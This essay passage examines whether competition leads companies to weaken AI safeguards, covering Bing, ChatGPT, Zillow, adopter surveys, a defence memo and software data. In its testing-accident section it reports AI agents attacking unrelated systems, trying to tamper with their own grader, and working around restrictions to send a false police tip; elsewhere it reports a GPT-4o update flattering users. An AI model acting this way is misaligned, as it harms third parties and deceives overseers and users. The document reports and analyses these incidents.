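Some users who talked to Microsoft's chatbot at length received threats or declarations of love. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft hurriedly added a safeguard that limited conversations to five questions each. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch against rushing to use the model without more training. The report does not prove that more training would have prevented the strange conversations, but it is fairly direct evidence that Microsoft knew the risk and chose speed.

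Bing gained little from launching its chatbot first. The web analytics firm StatCounter estimated that Bing had 3.4% of the world's search market at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point more than when the chatbot launched. Google's Bard followed six weeks after Bing's chatbot, soon enough for Google to keep its lead in search.

Search may be an unusually hard market to enter. Phones and browsers come with a search engine already chosen, and most people never change it. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default. A head start might still help in other markets, even though Bing's failed. But Bing's case shows that a company can give up safety for speed and get very little in return, a possibility that most of the formal models leave out.

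### ChatGPT and the value of being first

ChatGPT is the best evidence that launching first brings a lasting advantage. It reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. It still has more users than any other AI assistant.

The size of the remaining advantage depends on what one measures. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower for the end of May 2026. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) adds the time people spend on each assistant. The last column below multiplies the two figures to give a rough guide only.

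| Assistant | Monthly users | Share of all assistants' users | Minutes per user per month | Share of the three assistants' total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 215 | 71% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | 100 | 20% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | 120 | 9% |

ChatGPT's share of users had been above half until January, and the fall got a lot of news coverage. But the shares seem to come from adding up each assistant's users, so somebody who tries Gemini and keeps using ChatGPT counts for both, and ChatGPT can lose share without losing users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that Graphite, another research firm, counted visits to six chatbots in September 2026 and found that ChatGPT had more than 81% of them.

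A lead of this size could make rushing worthwhile. ChatGPT has about 62% of the combined users of ChatGPT and Gemini, close to the 61% threshold above which both firms rushed in the worked example based on Choi and colleagues' model. The match is a coincidence, but it gives some idea of how strong the temptation to rush can be.

Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on the web for Americans in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone remembers it. OpenAI was the first to release a chatbot that people liked. It is hard to tell afterward how much of a product's success came from being early and how much from being good, and only the advantage of being early gives a company a reason to skip safeguards.

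OpenAI could probably have tested ChatGPT for another two months and still launched before its main rivals, Bard and Claude. Both became available in March 2023, and Google, at least, was hurrying because of ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders couldn't know in November 2022 that they had this much time, and they had heard rumours about Anthropic. A company that doesn't know how close its rivals are may rush even when it has plenty of time.

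OpenAI has the most users, but its revenue was $7 billion lower than Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Pejic thinks OpenAI made a mistake by putting consumers ahead of businesses, which pay more readily. A first-mover advantage can therefore last for years in one part of a market and be worth little in another.

### A flattering update

Launching early helps a company less if it then has to withdraw the product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described bad plans or distorted beliefs. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later and finished within about a day.

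OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good scores. It decided to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

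Haste is not a documented cause here, and OpenAI did not blame a short schedule in its explanation. Another week of the same tests would have produced the same good scores, and the company already had the warning it needed. Competition may have mattered in another way, because companies want a model that people enjoy using, and people enjoy flattery. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to return to the new version every day. This case fits poorly with the idea that competition strengthens the safeguards customers notice, because customers noticed the flattery and at first preferred it.

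The withdrawal took little time because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers and the old version was still available. A company that lets people download its model can't withdraw it this way. The engineers lost their work on the update, and later updates had to pass more checks. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It therefore lost some of the time it had saved in April, because every later update went through a slower process.

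### Accidents during testing

OpenAI lost much more time after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for safety when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

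Neither Amodei nor Axios says that haste caused the breach. OpenAI's explanation was that it had underestimated the model and so wasn't monitoring it. Outside testers were complaining about short testing windows the same month, but any link between those and the breach is only a guess. More days of testing with the same weak precautions would also have given the agents more time to do damage. Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

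The delay after the breach is better documented than the cause. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, which was longer than some testers had been getting to examine a whole model. If better monitoring would have prevented the breach, and much of it could have been set up while the engineers were doing other work, then skipping it was a poor way to save time, even for a company that cared only about speed. That condition is very uncertain, since OpenAI also paused because the breach had changed its view of the danger.

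Amodei acknowledges that less severe incidents occurred across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. In September, Anthropic described four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to notice and report it.

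Haste isn't a documented cause of these incidents either. Anthropic described a faulty set-up in September and, in October, models that mostly worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Rushing makes set-up mistakes more likely, but so do tiredness and inexperience.

The suspension takes time away from safety testing. The company can't run an evaluation of how a model behaves on the open internet as it normally would, so it has to rebuild the evaluation around imitation websites or postpone it. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers will have less time for the next model because of the accident with the last one.

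### Zillow's house-buying algorithm

An adopter usually has less at stake than this, but it can still lose a business. Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It based its offers on software that estimated what each house would sell for a few months later. Employees who knew the local markets could check and adjust the price.

In 2021 Zillow was well behind its main rival, Opendoor. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers started a programme called Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up", to buy houses faster. They raised offers and limited how far the pricing experts could change the algorithm's figures. The experts' review served as a safeguard but slowed purchases, so this is the clearest case here of a company weakening a check to keep up with a competitor.

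It worked for a few months. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. House prices then began to rise more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much for many of the houses. On 2 November it announced that it would close its house-buying business. It wrote down the value of the houses it owned by $304 million, expected to lose another $240–265 million in the following quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Selling the remaining houses took several more months.

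Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of predicting house prices, not the hurry. He had a point, since Opendoor stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the market worsened. A more careful Zillow might have lost money too, but it would have owned fewer overpriced houses when prices changed. Its managers dropped the check even though the company, unlike the garages that passed faulty cars, was going to pay for most of its own mistakes.

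## What people in organisations adopting AI say holds safeguards back

Zillow's managers weakened a check to catch up with a competitor, and outsiders learned about it because the business failed. Most organisations that adopt AI leave no such record, so researchers have to ask the people who work there what holds safeguards back. The answers differ widely on how much speed matters. It ranks first in one survey and is missing from another's published list of obstacles.

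### Knowledge, money or speed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey by Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey. About 500 organisations answered it between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or decisions about AI investment. AI governance means the rules and roles an organisation uses to control its AI. The survey did not cover China.

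Respondents named the main obstacles to "responsible AI" measures, which include most safeguards as well as practices such as keeping records of how a team built a model. They could choose several obstacles, and on average they chose more than two.

A similar question in Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) did include speed as an answer option. Between February and May 2025, 351 people took part, 91% of them from organisations that operate in the United States. The results on obstacles cover the 316 participants whose organisations were at least considering generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

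| Obstacle | Stanford HAI, 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 | Gradient Flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting speed to market first | Not listed | Not listed | 45% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| Lack of budget or other resources | 45% | 48% | 34% |
| Unclear regulation | 40% | 41% | Not reported |
| Technical limits | 32% | 38% | Not reported |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% | Not reported |
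| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% | 33% (technical leaders only) |

Stanford's respondents could choose "other", and 0% did. This is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter to them, because survey respondents mostly pick from the answers listed. Suppose the furniture shop's lead engineer takes both surveys after the testing window has shrunk to a week. The engineer might tick "resource constraints" on Stanford's list, since a second tester would have helped. Speed to market is the obvious choice on Gradient Flow's list for the same situation.

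The list of options can also lead people to overstate time pressure. An option about speed reminds them of rushed launches they have seen, and blaming the schedule is more comfortable than admitting that nobody on the team knows how to test for bias.

Answers also depend on who is asked. Among the technical leaders Gradient Flow surveyed, who ranged from engineering managers to chief executives, 56% named speed to market and a third named a lack of support from executives. Only 14% of Stanford's respondents named a lack of executive support. Some of them make decisions about AI investment themselves, which may make them less likely to see executives as the obstacle.

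Both surveys have sponsors with something to sell. McKinsey advises companies on AI. Pacific AI paid for Gradient Flow's survey and helped recruit participants through its newsletter. Pacific AI's *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes the company as a "healthcare AI governance company". The company therefore benefits if people believe that governance is falling behind.

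Gradient Flow also overstates its own result. The obstacle that 45% of respondents chose was that their organisation prioritises speed over governance, and the answer doesn't mention rivals. Gradient Flow calls this "pressure to ship quickly" in its summary and says in its conclusion that nearly half "admit to prioritizing speed over safety". But an organisation can put speed first without being pressured to, and many of the respondents may have been complaining about their bosses rather than admitting to anything.

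These organisations also do not seem to be rushing to adopt AI. Only 30% had put generative AI into regular use, and 42% planned one or two new uses in the following year. Gradient Flow describes this as "deliberate caution".

Speed to market was an obstacle for 54% of respondents at small companies (up to 500 employees) and 49% at large ones (over 5,000). The overall figure was 45%, which implies a share of about 37% at medium-sized companies. Medium-sized companies were also the most likely to have an AI policy (81%) and yearly training on safe use (79%). Clear rules may reduce the conflict between speed and safeguards, or companies that are in less of a hurry may have more time to write rules.

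Speed, lack of knowledge and lack of money are all common obstacles for adopters, and the surveys can't show which is the largest. The obstacles also overlap. For example, a company that is short of time may cancel training, and a year later its staff will truthfully report that they lack knowledge.

### What the same managers say about delay

In the Stanford survey, 16% of respondents (up from 12% a year earlier) said responsible-AI policies had slowed their time to market, and 19% (up from 14%) said the policies had sped it up. Most respondents chose neither answer. With about 500 respondents, the three-point gap between those reporting a slowdown and those reporting a speed-up could easily be chance.

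This weakly supports the claim that the delay is small, since far more respondents would probably complain if these policies regularly held up launches. But many of the respondents run the policies and have a reason to view them favourably. A policy also causes no delay if nobody follows it. The question is about policies in general, so the answers don't distinguish a company that tests every system for a month from one that has only a two-page policy document.

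Unfinished safeguards sometimes hold back AI adoption, which is the reverse of what the pressure claim suggests. When asked what stops organisations from using AI agents as widely as they would like, 62% of the survey's respondents named concerns about security and risk, far more than named any other obstacle.

### Approving AI despite doubts

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports on a much larger survey, in which 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision makers said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called their concerns "extreme" but said they had been overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Trend Micro's AI business, which sells security software, commissioned Sapio Research to run the survey in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region,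 according to TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026).

Even a security manager who gets two impatient emails, finishes the review and then approves the system could truthfully answer that they felt pressured. The figure doesn't show how many people gave in, or which safeguards they dropped.

The phrase "competitors and internal demand" also combines two causes. Internal demand includes employees who want a chatbot to write their reports, and they would want one even if the company had no competitors. Rachel Jin, who heads the AI business, describes deployment as "driven by competitive pressure", but the survey is much stronger evidence that companies are under pressure than that the pressure comes from competitors.

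Trend Micro found that 41% of respondents saw unclear regulation or compliance standards as a barrier, the same share as in Stanford's survey. More time would not help these organisations much, because they don't know what the rules require of them.

### What practitioners told interviewers

Interviews can show how an obstacle works, which tick-box answers can't. Three studies from the early 2020s shaped much of the later research, although they mainly covered technology companies rather than firms like the furniture shop.

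In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness, meaning that an AI system doesn't treat some groups of people worse than others. Fairness work often depended on individuals raising problems on their own initiative while products moved quickly towards launch. A checklist could make that work an official part of the schedule, but only if it fitted the way the team already worked; otherwise people would tick the boxes and carry on as before.

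Bogdana Rakova and colleagues followed in 2021 with interviews of 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. The main obstacle was incentives. Companies measured staff by things like revenue and product delivery, which gave little credit for preventing harm. An employee who spent a month preventing a problem could look less productive than one who spent it shipping a feature.

In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described staff whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. Their companies organised work around launches and rewarded what they could count, which seldom included ethics. The ethics staff generally could not stop a release, so they had to persuade product teams to make changes, and people who objected took a personal risk. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the staff needed to persuade those teams.

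Competition could make each of these problems worse, but a company without competitors can still set launch dates, reward employees for shipping products and give its ethics staff no authority.

Sometimes the pressure comes from a customer. Findlay and Seah (2020), in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, quote a participant at their Singapore workshop who built systems for other companies. The terms of the contract left little room for ethics, and the work came down to "meeting deadlines and getting things ready". A contractor in this position has already won the job over its rivals. If the client had written a privacy review into the contract, the contractor would have had the same reason to do the review as to meet the deadlines.

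More recent research is less gloomy. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers sometimes discovered bias "by happenstance". Since 2023, many practitioners have described regular fairness tests, specialist jobs and checks that a system must pass before the company uses it. Madaio and colleagues returned to checklists in 2024 and found data scientists and product managers adapting them to their own work. At some companies, good records of how a model performs now count towards an employee's performance targets, which addresses the problem Rakova and colleagues found.

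This progress happened while competition in AI was becoming much fiercer, which suggests that safeguards are possible in a competitive market. Competition may still have done harm, since safeguards might have improved faster without it.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies still give safety work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report that the people doing it still lack expertise or training. At least 81 papers must therefore report both, so many practitioners probably face both problems.

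Deng and colleagues give examples of mistakes caused by a lack of expertise. Some practitioners tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used selected results to argue that their model was fair. Another week before launch would not have helped these teams without more expertise.

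In regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to someone who knew how to do it. They therefore set aside time for the tests without ensuring that they were done well.

These counts have limits. A paper that mentions low priority counts once, whether it reports two interviews or two hundred survey answers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had written papers eligible for the review. People who agree to such interviews tend to care about responsible AI, so they may describe as neglect what their colleagues would call sensible prioritising.

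Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company has an ethics review that can no longer change its decisions. Frimpong argues that competition causes this by shortening reviews and leaving ethics teams with only an advisory role. The argument is plausible, but it rests on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Such documents can show that a team had little influence, but they seldom show why, and they do not cover ordinary organisations adopting AI.

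### What 272 experts think of the race

Experts on AI risk rate competition as one of the most serious dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

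For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. "Competitive dynamics" received an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

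These numbers summarise opinions, not observed events. The experts know the field but have no record of accurate forecasting, and in earlier research domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The experts here rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so people who study races rated the danger of races. The description of the "practical" measures was deliberately brief, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

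The panel's view is also not independent of the evidence in earlier sections. The Anh Han, who helped build some of the race models and ran the two-pound experiment, coauthored the paper, and many of his coauthors served on the panel. If experts worry about races partly because they have read the models, their agreement adds less evidence than 272 independent opinions would.

The study is even less useful for adopters, because it defines competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors", which leaves out nearly every company that uses AI. However, the experts rated national security as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and the US military has since ordered its staff to adopt AI faster.

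### The US defence department puts it in writing

Few organisations say openly that they accept more risk to move faster. The US Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, did so in a 9 January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the secretary tells senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

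The memo turns this into instructions:

- The department must be able to put the latest AI models to use within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Officials must report each month on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI, and rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact.
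- Staff must treat decisions about risk "as if we were at war".

Testing is on a list of areas where the department must "eliminate blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the blockers. The instruction could also mean removing whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of testers, which would help safeguards.

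The military has a better argument for speed than most adopters. If an enemy can plan an attack in minutes and American officers need hours, the delay may cause deaths. But untested AI may also cause deaths, and the memo concludes that one risk outweighs the other without estimating either.

The argument is also much weaker for office work, which the memo covers too. The memo calls for giving AI to all three million military and civilian personnel through a platform called GenAI.mil. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the platform had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 when it launched in December 2025, and they use it for everything from routine paperwork to combat operations. An adversary would gain little if the department spent another month testing an assistant that summarises travel claims. The Navy has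 since made the same trade-off in its own strategy.

The 30-day rule does not have to make testing careless. The department's testers could do much of the work before a model's release if they got early access, and some tests can run again automatically on each new model. But the incentives all favour speed and adoption. The memo requires the department to measure speed, use and effect on missions, and bases future funding mainly on use and effect. Its public text does not require the department to measure accidents or the faults that testers catch. Rakova and colleagues described the same problem in companies.

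### Rivals, managers and the fear of missing out

The memo also shows how competition between organisations becomes pressure from managers within one. The department's rivals are foreign armed forces, but a project leader in Virginia never meets them and instead sees a monthly ranking by speed, drawn up by managers. The same thing happened at the furniture shop. If a survey asked what shortened the tests, the managing director would probably name the competitor and the engineers would name the director. Both would be right, but the survey would count their answers as different obstacles.

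The remedy depends on which answer is closer to the truth. If a company would lose its customers by waiting, it needs a law or an agreement that makes its rivals wait too. If the date came from a manager who wanted good news for a board meeting, the company can move it on its own.

Pressure from investors is harder to classify. A start-up that must show a working product before its money runs out is under real pressure, even if it has no direct rival. An established company whose shareholders like to hear about AI has more freedom, although its managers may not feel that way.

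Organisations can fear missing out even when no rival is ahead of them. A hospital that buys an AI system because every other hospital seems to have one will lose few patients by taking three more months over the privacy review. Adopters' fear may rest on little more than a conference talk or a salesperson's slides, and learning what other organisations actually use might be enough to dispel it. They could start with Gradient Flow's survey, in which 70% of organisations had no generative AI in regular use.

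None of the surveys separates these causes. A better survey would ask who set the launch date the last time the organisation shortened a safeguard, and what the organisation would have lost by launching two weeks later.

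## What software and project data say about early and late work

Surveys record people's opinions about the burden of safeguards, but some software teams have logged the minutes they spent on each fault. Researchers can use these logs to test the main argument for starting safety work early, which is that faults take longer to fix the later people find them. Few of the records concern AI safeguards, but an adopter's AI project is mostly a software project, and its managers tend to borrow rules of thumb from software.

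### The cost-of-change curve

An early mistake can become harder to fix as other work is built on it. If the furniture shop's plan says that the assistant will keep full chat transcripts, a reviewer can get that line changed in a conversation. Eight weeks later, the engineers have to change the database, backup routine and tests they built from it.

The software engineer Barry Boehm quantified this idea in 1976 and again in a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. His cost-of-change curve used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In the larger projects, the cost of fixing a fault rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered, while in small projects it rose less steeply.

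Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence behind the rule and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine earlier sources, but by their count only Boehm's used data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples. Even so, in a small survey about 11 common beliefs in software engineering, working developers agreed most strongly that mistakes in a system's requirements are cheapest to fix early.

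The rule that software faults cost more to fix later is poorly documented but may still be true. At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, though they did not supply the raw data. For some minor faults, however, NASA's Johnson Space Center found almost no rise, with fixes taking 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

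### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Many teams built banking systems, consumer applications or medical devices. Developers timed their work in minutes and noted the stages at which each fault arose and was removed. The table shows the median minutes of work per fault.

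| Stage at which the fault arose | At the first check recorded | At integration testing | At the last test recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | No figure | 24 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The largest increase was threefold, far below a hundredfold. It was for planning mistakes that remained until developers tested individual parts of the program, and it was the only statistically significant difference.

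A smaller rise may still exist. At integration testing, when a team combines its code with other people's, faults took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as at the first check in all four rows that have both figures. The researchers counted a difference only if it was significant at the 99% level and not trivially small, and the times for individual faults varied so much that a real doubling might not have met that standard. However, they divided all the time spent on a test by the number of faults it found, so a slow test that finds only two faults makes each appear to take a long time.

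The teams were also unusually disciplined. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list of their past mistakes, colleagues inspect it, and a coach checks the records. The teams removed 44% of their faults before coding. Faults found late may have been quick to fix because the teams had already caught the more time-consuming ones, which would support early review. Menzies and colleagues doubt that the process changes a project that much, but they disclose that two of them worked for the institute that developed it.

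The study's biggest limitation when applied to safeguards is that developers logged effort rather than elapsed time. A 33-minute fix can hold up a launch for a week if the only person who understands the code is on holiday. The records also stop at delivery, and the study didn't consider how serious each fault was. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

Neither Boehm's curve nor the newer data can show that delay itself makes a fault harder to fix, because faults were not randomly assigned to be fixed early or late. A fault that escapes five checks is probably harder to understand than one that a colleague spots on the first day, and it might have taken just as long to fix then. This may explain some of the steepness in the older data.

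### Mistakes that later work depends on

Menzies and colleagues think the rule may still hold in very large or complex systems, in software that must not fail, and in badly run projects. One example they give is an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be too expensive to change later. But a team can still revise the software for a lift or a radar display if the connections between the parts are clear.

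The same distinction suggests which AI faults are worth looking for early. Suppose a bank trains a model to assess loan applications, then learns in the last month that it had no right to use the medical details in its records. The engineers can delete those details in a minute, but they then have to retrain the model, the testers have to repeat their work, and the new model may not be accurate enough to use. If the bank instead learns in the last month that its rejection letters sound rude, someone can rewrite them in an afternoon.

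How hard a decision is to change probably depends more on how much later work relies on it than on how long ago it was made. A lot of later work usually relies on the choice of data or system architecture. Privacy and ethics reviews of a plan look mainly at such choices, so the cost-of-change argument applies better to these reviews than to tests for wrong answers. This is an inference from ordinary software, not from direct measurements of AI safeguards.

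The cost may also jump at release, as the example of third-party cookies suggested, but the 171 projects can't show by how much.

### A 40-week project

An early review can save a lot of time even if Boehm's curve is wrong. Suppose a project takes 40 weeks and needs a three-week review (all figures are invented). If the review comes at the end, everyone waits for it, so it adds three weeks, or 7.5%. If there is a 25% chance that the reviewer finds a fault that takes eight weeks to fix, the expected delay is 3 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 weeks. Three in four such projects would be three weeks late, and one in four would be eleven weeks late.

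If the reviewer instead starts early, while the engineers work on something that doesn't depend on the result, the review adds no time as long as it fits within the slack. The same fault then takes one week to correct, so the expected delay is at most 0.25 weeks, and less if the correction also fits within the slack.

The early review saves at least 4.75 weeks. Taking the review off the critical path saves three of those weeks, and faster rework saves only 1.75. These savings depend on the assumptions.

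| Plan | Weeks spent waiting for reviewers | Expected weeks of rework | Expected delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at the end, fault takes 8 weeks to fix | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Review at the end, fault takes 3 weeks to fix | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Review at the end, fault takes 1 week to fix | 3 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Early review that fits within slack | 0 | At most 0.25 | At most 0.25 |
| Early review with only one week of slack | 2 | At most 0.25 | At most 2.25 |
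| Early review that misses half the faults, then a one-week check at the end | 1 | At most 1.13 | At most 2.13 |

In the second row, a late fix takes three times as long as an early one, which matches the largest rise in the 171 projects. In the third row, a late fix takes no longer than an early one, and the early review still saves three weeks. Even a manager who doesn't believe in Boehm's curve therefore has a good reason to start the review early, provided that the rest of the team has something useful to do in the meantime.

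If the engineers can't start until the reviewer has approved the data, an early review delays the project just as much as a late one, although the rework still takes less effort.

The last row of the table is the most realistic for many AI systems, because a reviewer can't find every fault in a plan. Its result depends heavily on how much the early review catches. If it catches nothing, the project must still wait for the final check, and the fault still takes eight weeks to fix.

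The same three-week review at the end adds proportionally more time to a shorter project, lengthening an eight-week release cycle by 37.5%. A team that stopped work during every review would spend three weeks out of every eleven waiting. If the engineers start on the next release during the review, each release still reaches customers three weeks later, but the team can release as often as it would without reviews. That helps a company with a steady stream of small improvements, but not one racing to launch its first product.

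These delays also affect the incentive to skip the review. In the earlier race example where a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, a firm that expects the review to cause a five-week delay gains by skipping it if its risk of losing the prize is below about 5.6%. With a delay of 0.25 weeks, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

### What deadlines do to the work

A team that plans its safeguards early may still cut them when the deadline approaches. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on how software developers work when time is short. Most of the high-quality studies found that developers under time pressure became more productive but the quality of their work fell. Researchers noticed the effects of time pressure most often during quality assurance, which includes testing. This fits what happened to the furniture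 shop's testing window, since testing comes late and absorbs earlier delays.

Most cost-estimation models assume that squeezing a schedule increases the total hours worked, whereas the studies mostly found that people got more done under time pressure. Both could be right for different amounts of pressure. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, found a U-shaped relationship between time pressure and both project length and effort. Some pressure went with shorter projects, but past a certain point more pressure went with longer ones. They found no significant effect on quality, whereas most of the better studies in the later review did.

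Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, modeled both budget and schedule pressure with U-shaped curves. They found the curve for budget pressure but no significant curve for schedule pressure. The idea that a little schedule pressure helps and a lot backfires is therefore plausible but not well established.

If it's right, scheduling a launch a week earlier may do no harm, but scheduling it two months earlier may make it later than originally planned. Neither result shows whether the team kept its safeguards, because a team can finish sooner by dropping pointless meetings or by dropping testing.

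Kuutila and colleagues also found that time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating how much work a project needs. They cite research in which 60–80% of software projects overran. A company with no rivals can make the same errors, which is a reason not to blame competition for every rushed test. But competition can also distort an estimate. The furniture shop's engineers, for example, may feel obliged to give an estimate that fits the date their managing director has promised.

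Estimation errors make it harder to tell what pressure causes. A project that is harder than expected runs late, which puts its team under pressure, and the difficulty may also cause more faults. Someone who compares rushed projects with relaxed ones could then mistakenly blame the pressure for those faults.

Knowledge seems to change how people respond to time pressure. In one study that Kuutila and colleagues mention, professional accountants performed better under pressure, while students performed worse. If the same is true of AI safeguards, haste will do the most damage in organisations whose staff don't know how to test for bias or protect personal data. The surveys of adopters listed speed and lack of knowledge as separate obstacles, but each could make the other worse.

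Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled developers who care about quality but take shortcuts because they fear that a missed deadline will hurt their careers. Managers often add slack to deadlines to prevent this, but in the model the extra time does not always preserve quality. Organisations that want honest testing may also need to make it safe for employees to say that they need more time.

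### Whether fast teams are less careful

The best-known evidence that speed and quality can go together comes from DORA, a research group at Google that surveys people who develop software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. The survey measures throughput, which includes how often a team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It also measures instability, which covers how many releases need immediate repair and how many the team makes only because of an incident.

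DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". Its researchers sorted survey answers into seven types of team. The two best types, with 20% of respondents each, were fast and stable, while another 10% were in teams that struggled with almost everything. But 15% were in stable teams that did valuable work at a slower pace, and another 17% had stable systems but processes that wasted their effort.

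This shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not what would happen if a particular team cut its testing. Automated tests and a well-designed system could make one team faster and more stable than another, and either team might still gain a week by skipping a test.

In its 2024 survey of software development, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In the 2025 survey, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. People seem to have learned to release more code with AI before learning to keep it from breaking.

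The report's summary says that AI "improves" throughput and "increases" instability, which are stronger causal claims than its methods support. The researchers compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, as far as the survey could measure them, but nobody assigned AI tools at random. The researchers acknowledge the limitations of such data. A company in a hurry might both adopt AI early and release software carelessly because of its haste. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their AI use and their teams' releases.

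DORA checked whether unstable releases did less harm where people used more AI and found no evidence that they did. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. These results do not support the excuse that a fast team can repair its mistakes before they matter.

Part of the problem may be how managers use the time that AI saves. A developer told DORA's interviewers that stakeholders now expected more work sooner, so "deadlines and projects are on a shorter time crunch". According to TechTarget, Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, said of the survey results that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability "kind of comes second". In these accounts the pressure comes from managers, who may or may not be thinking of a competitor.

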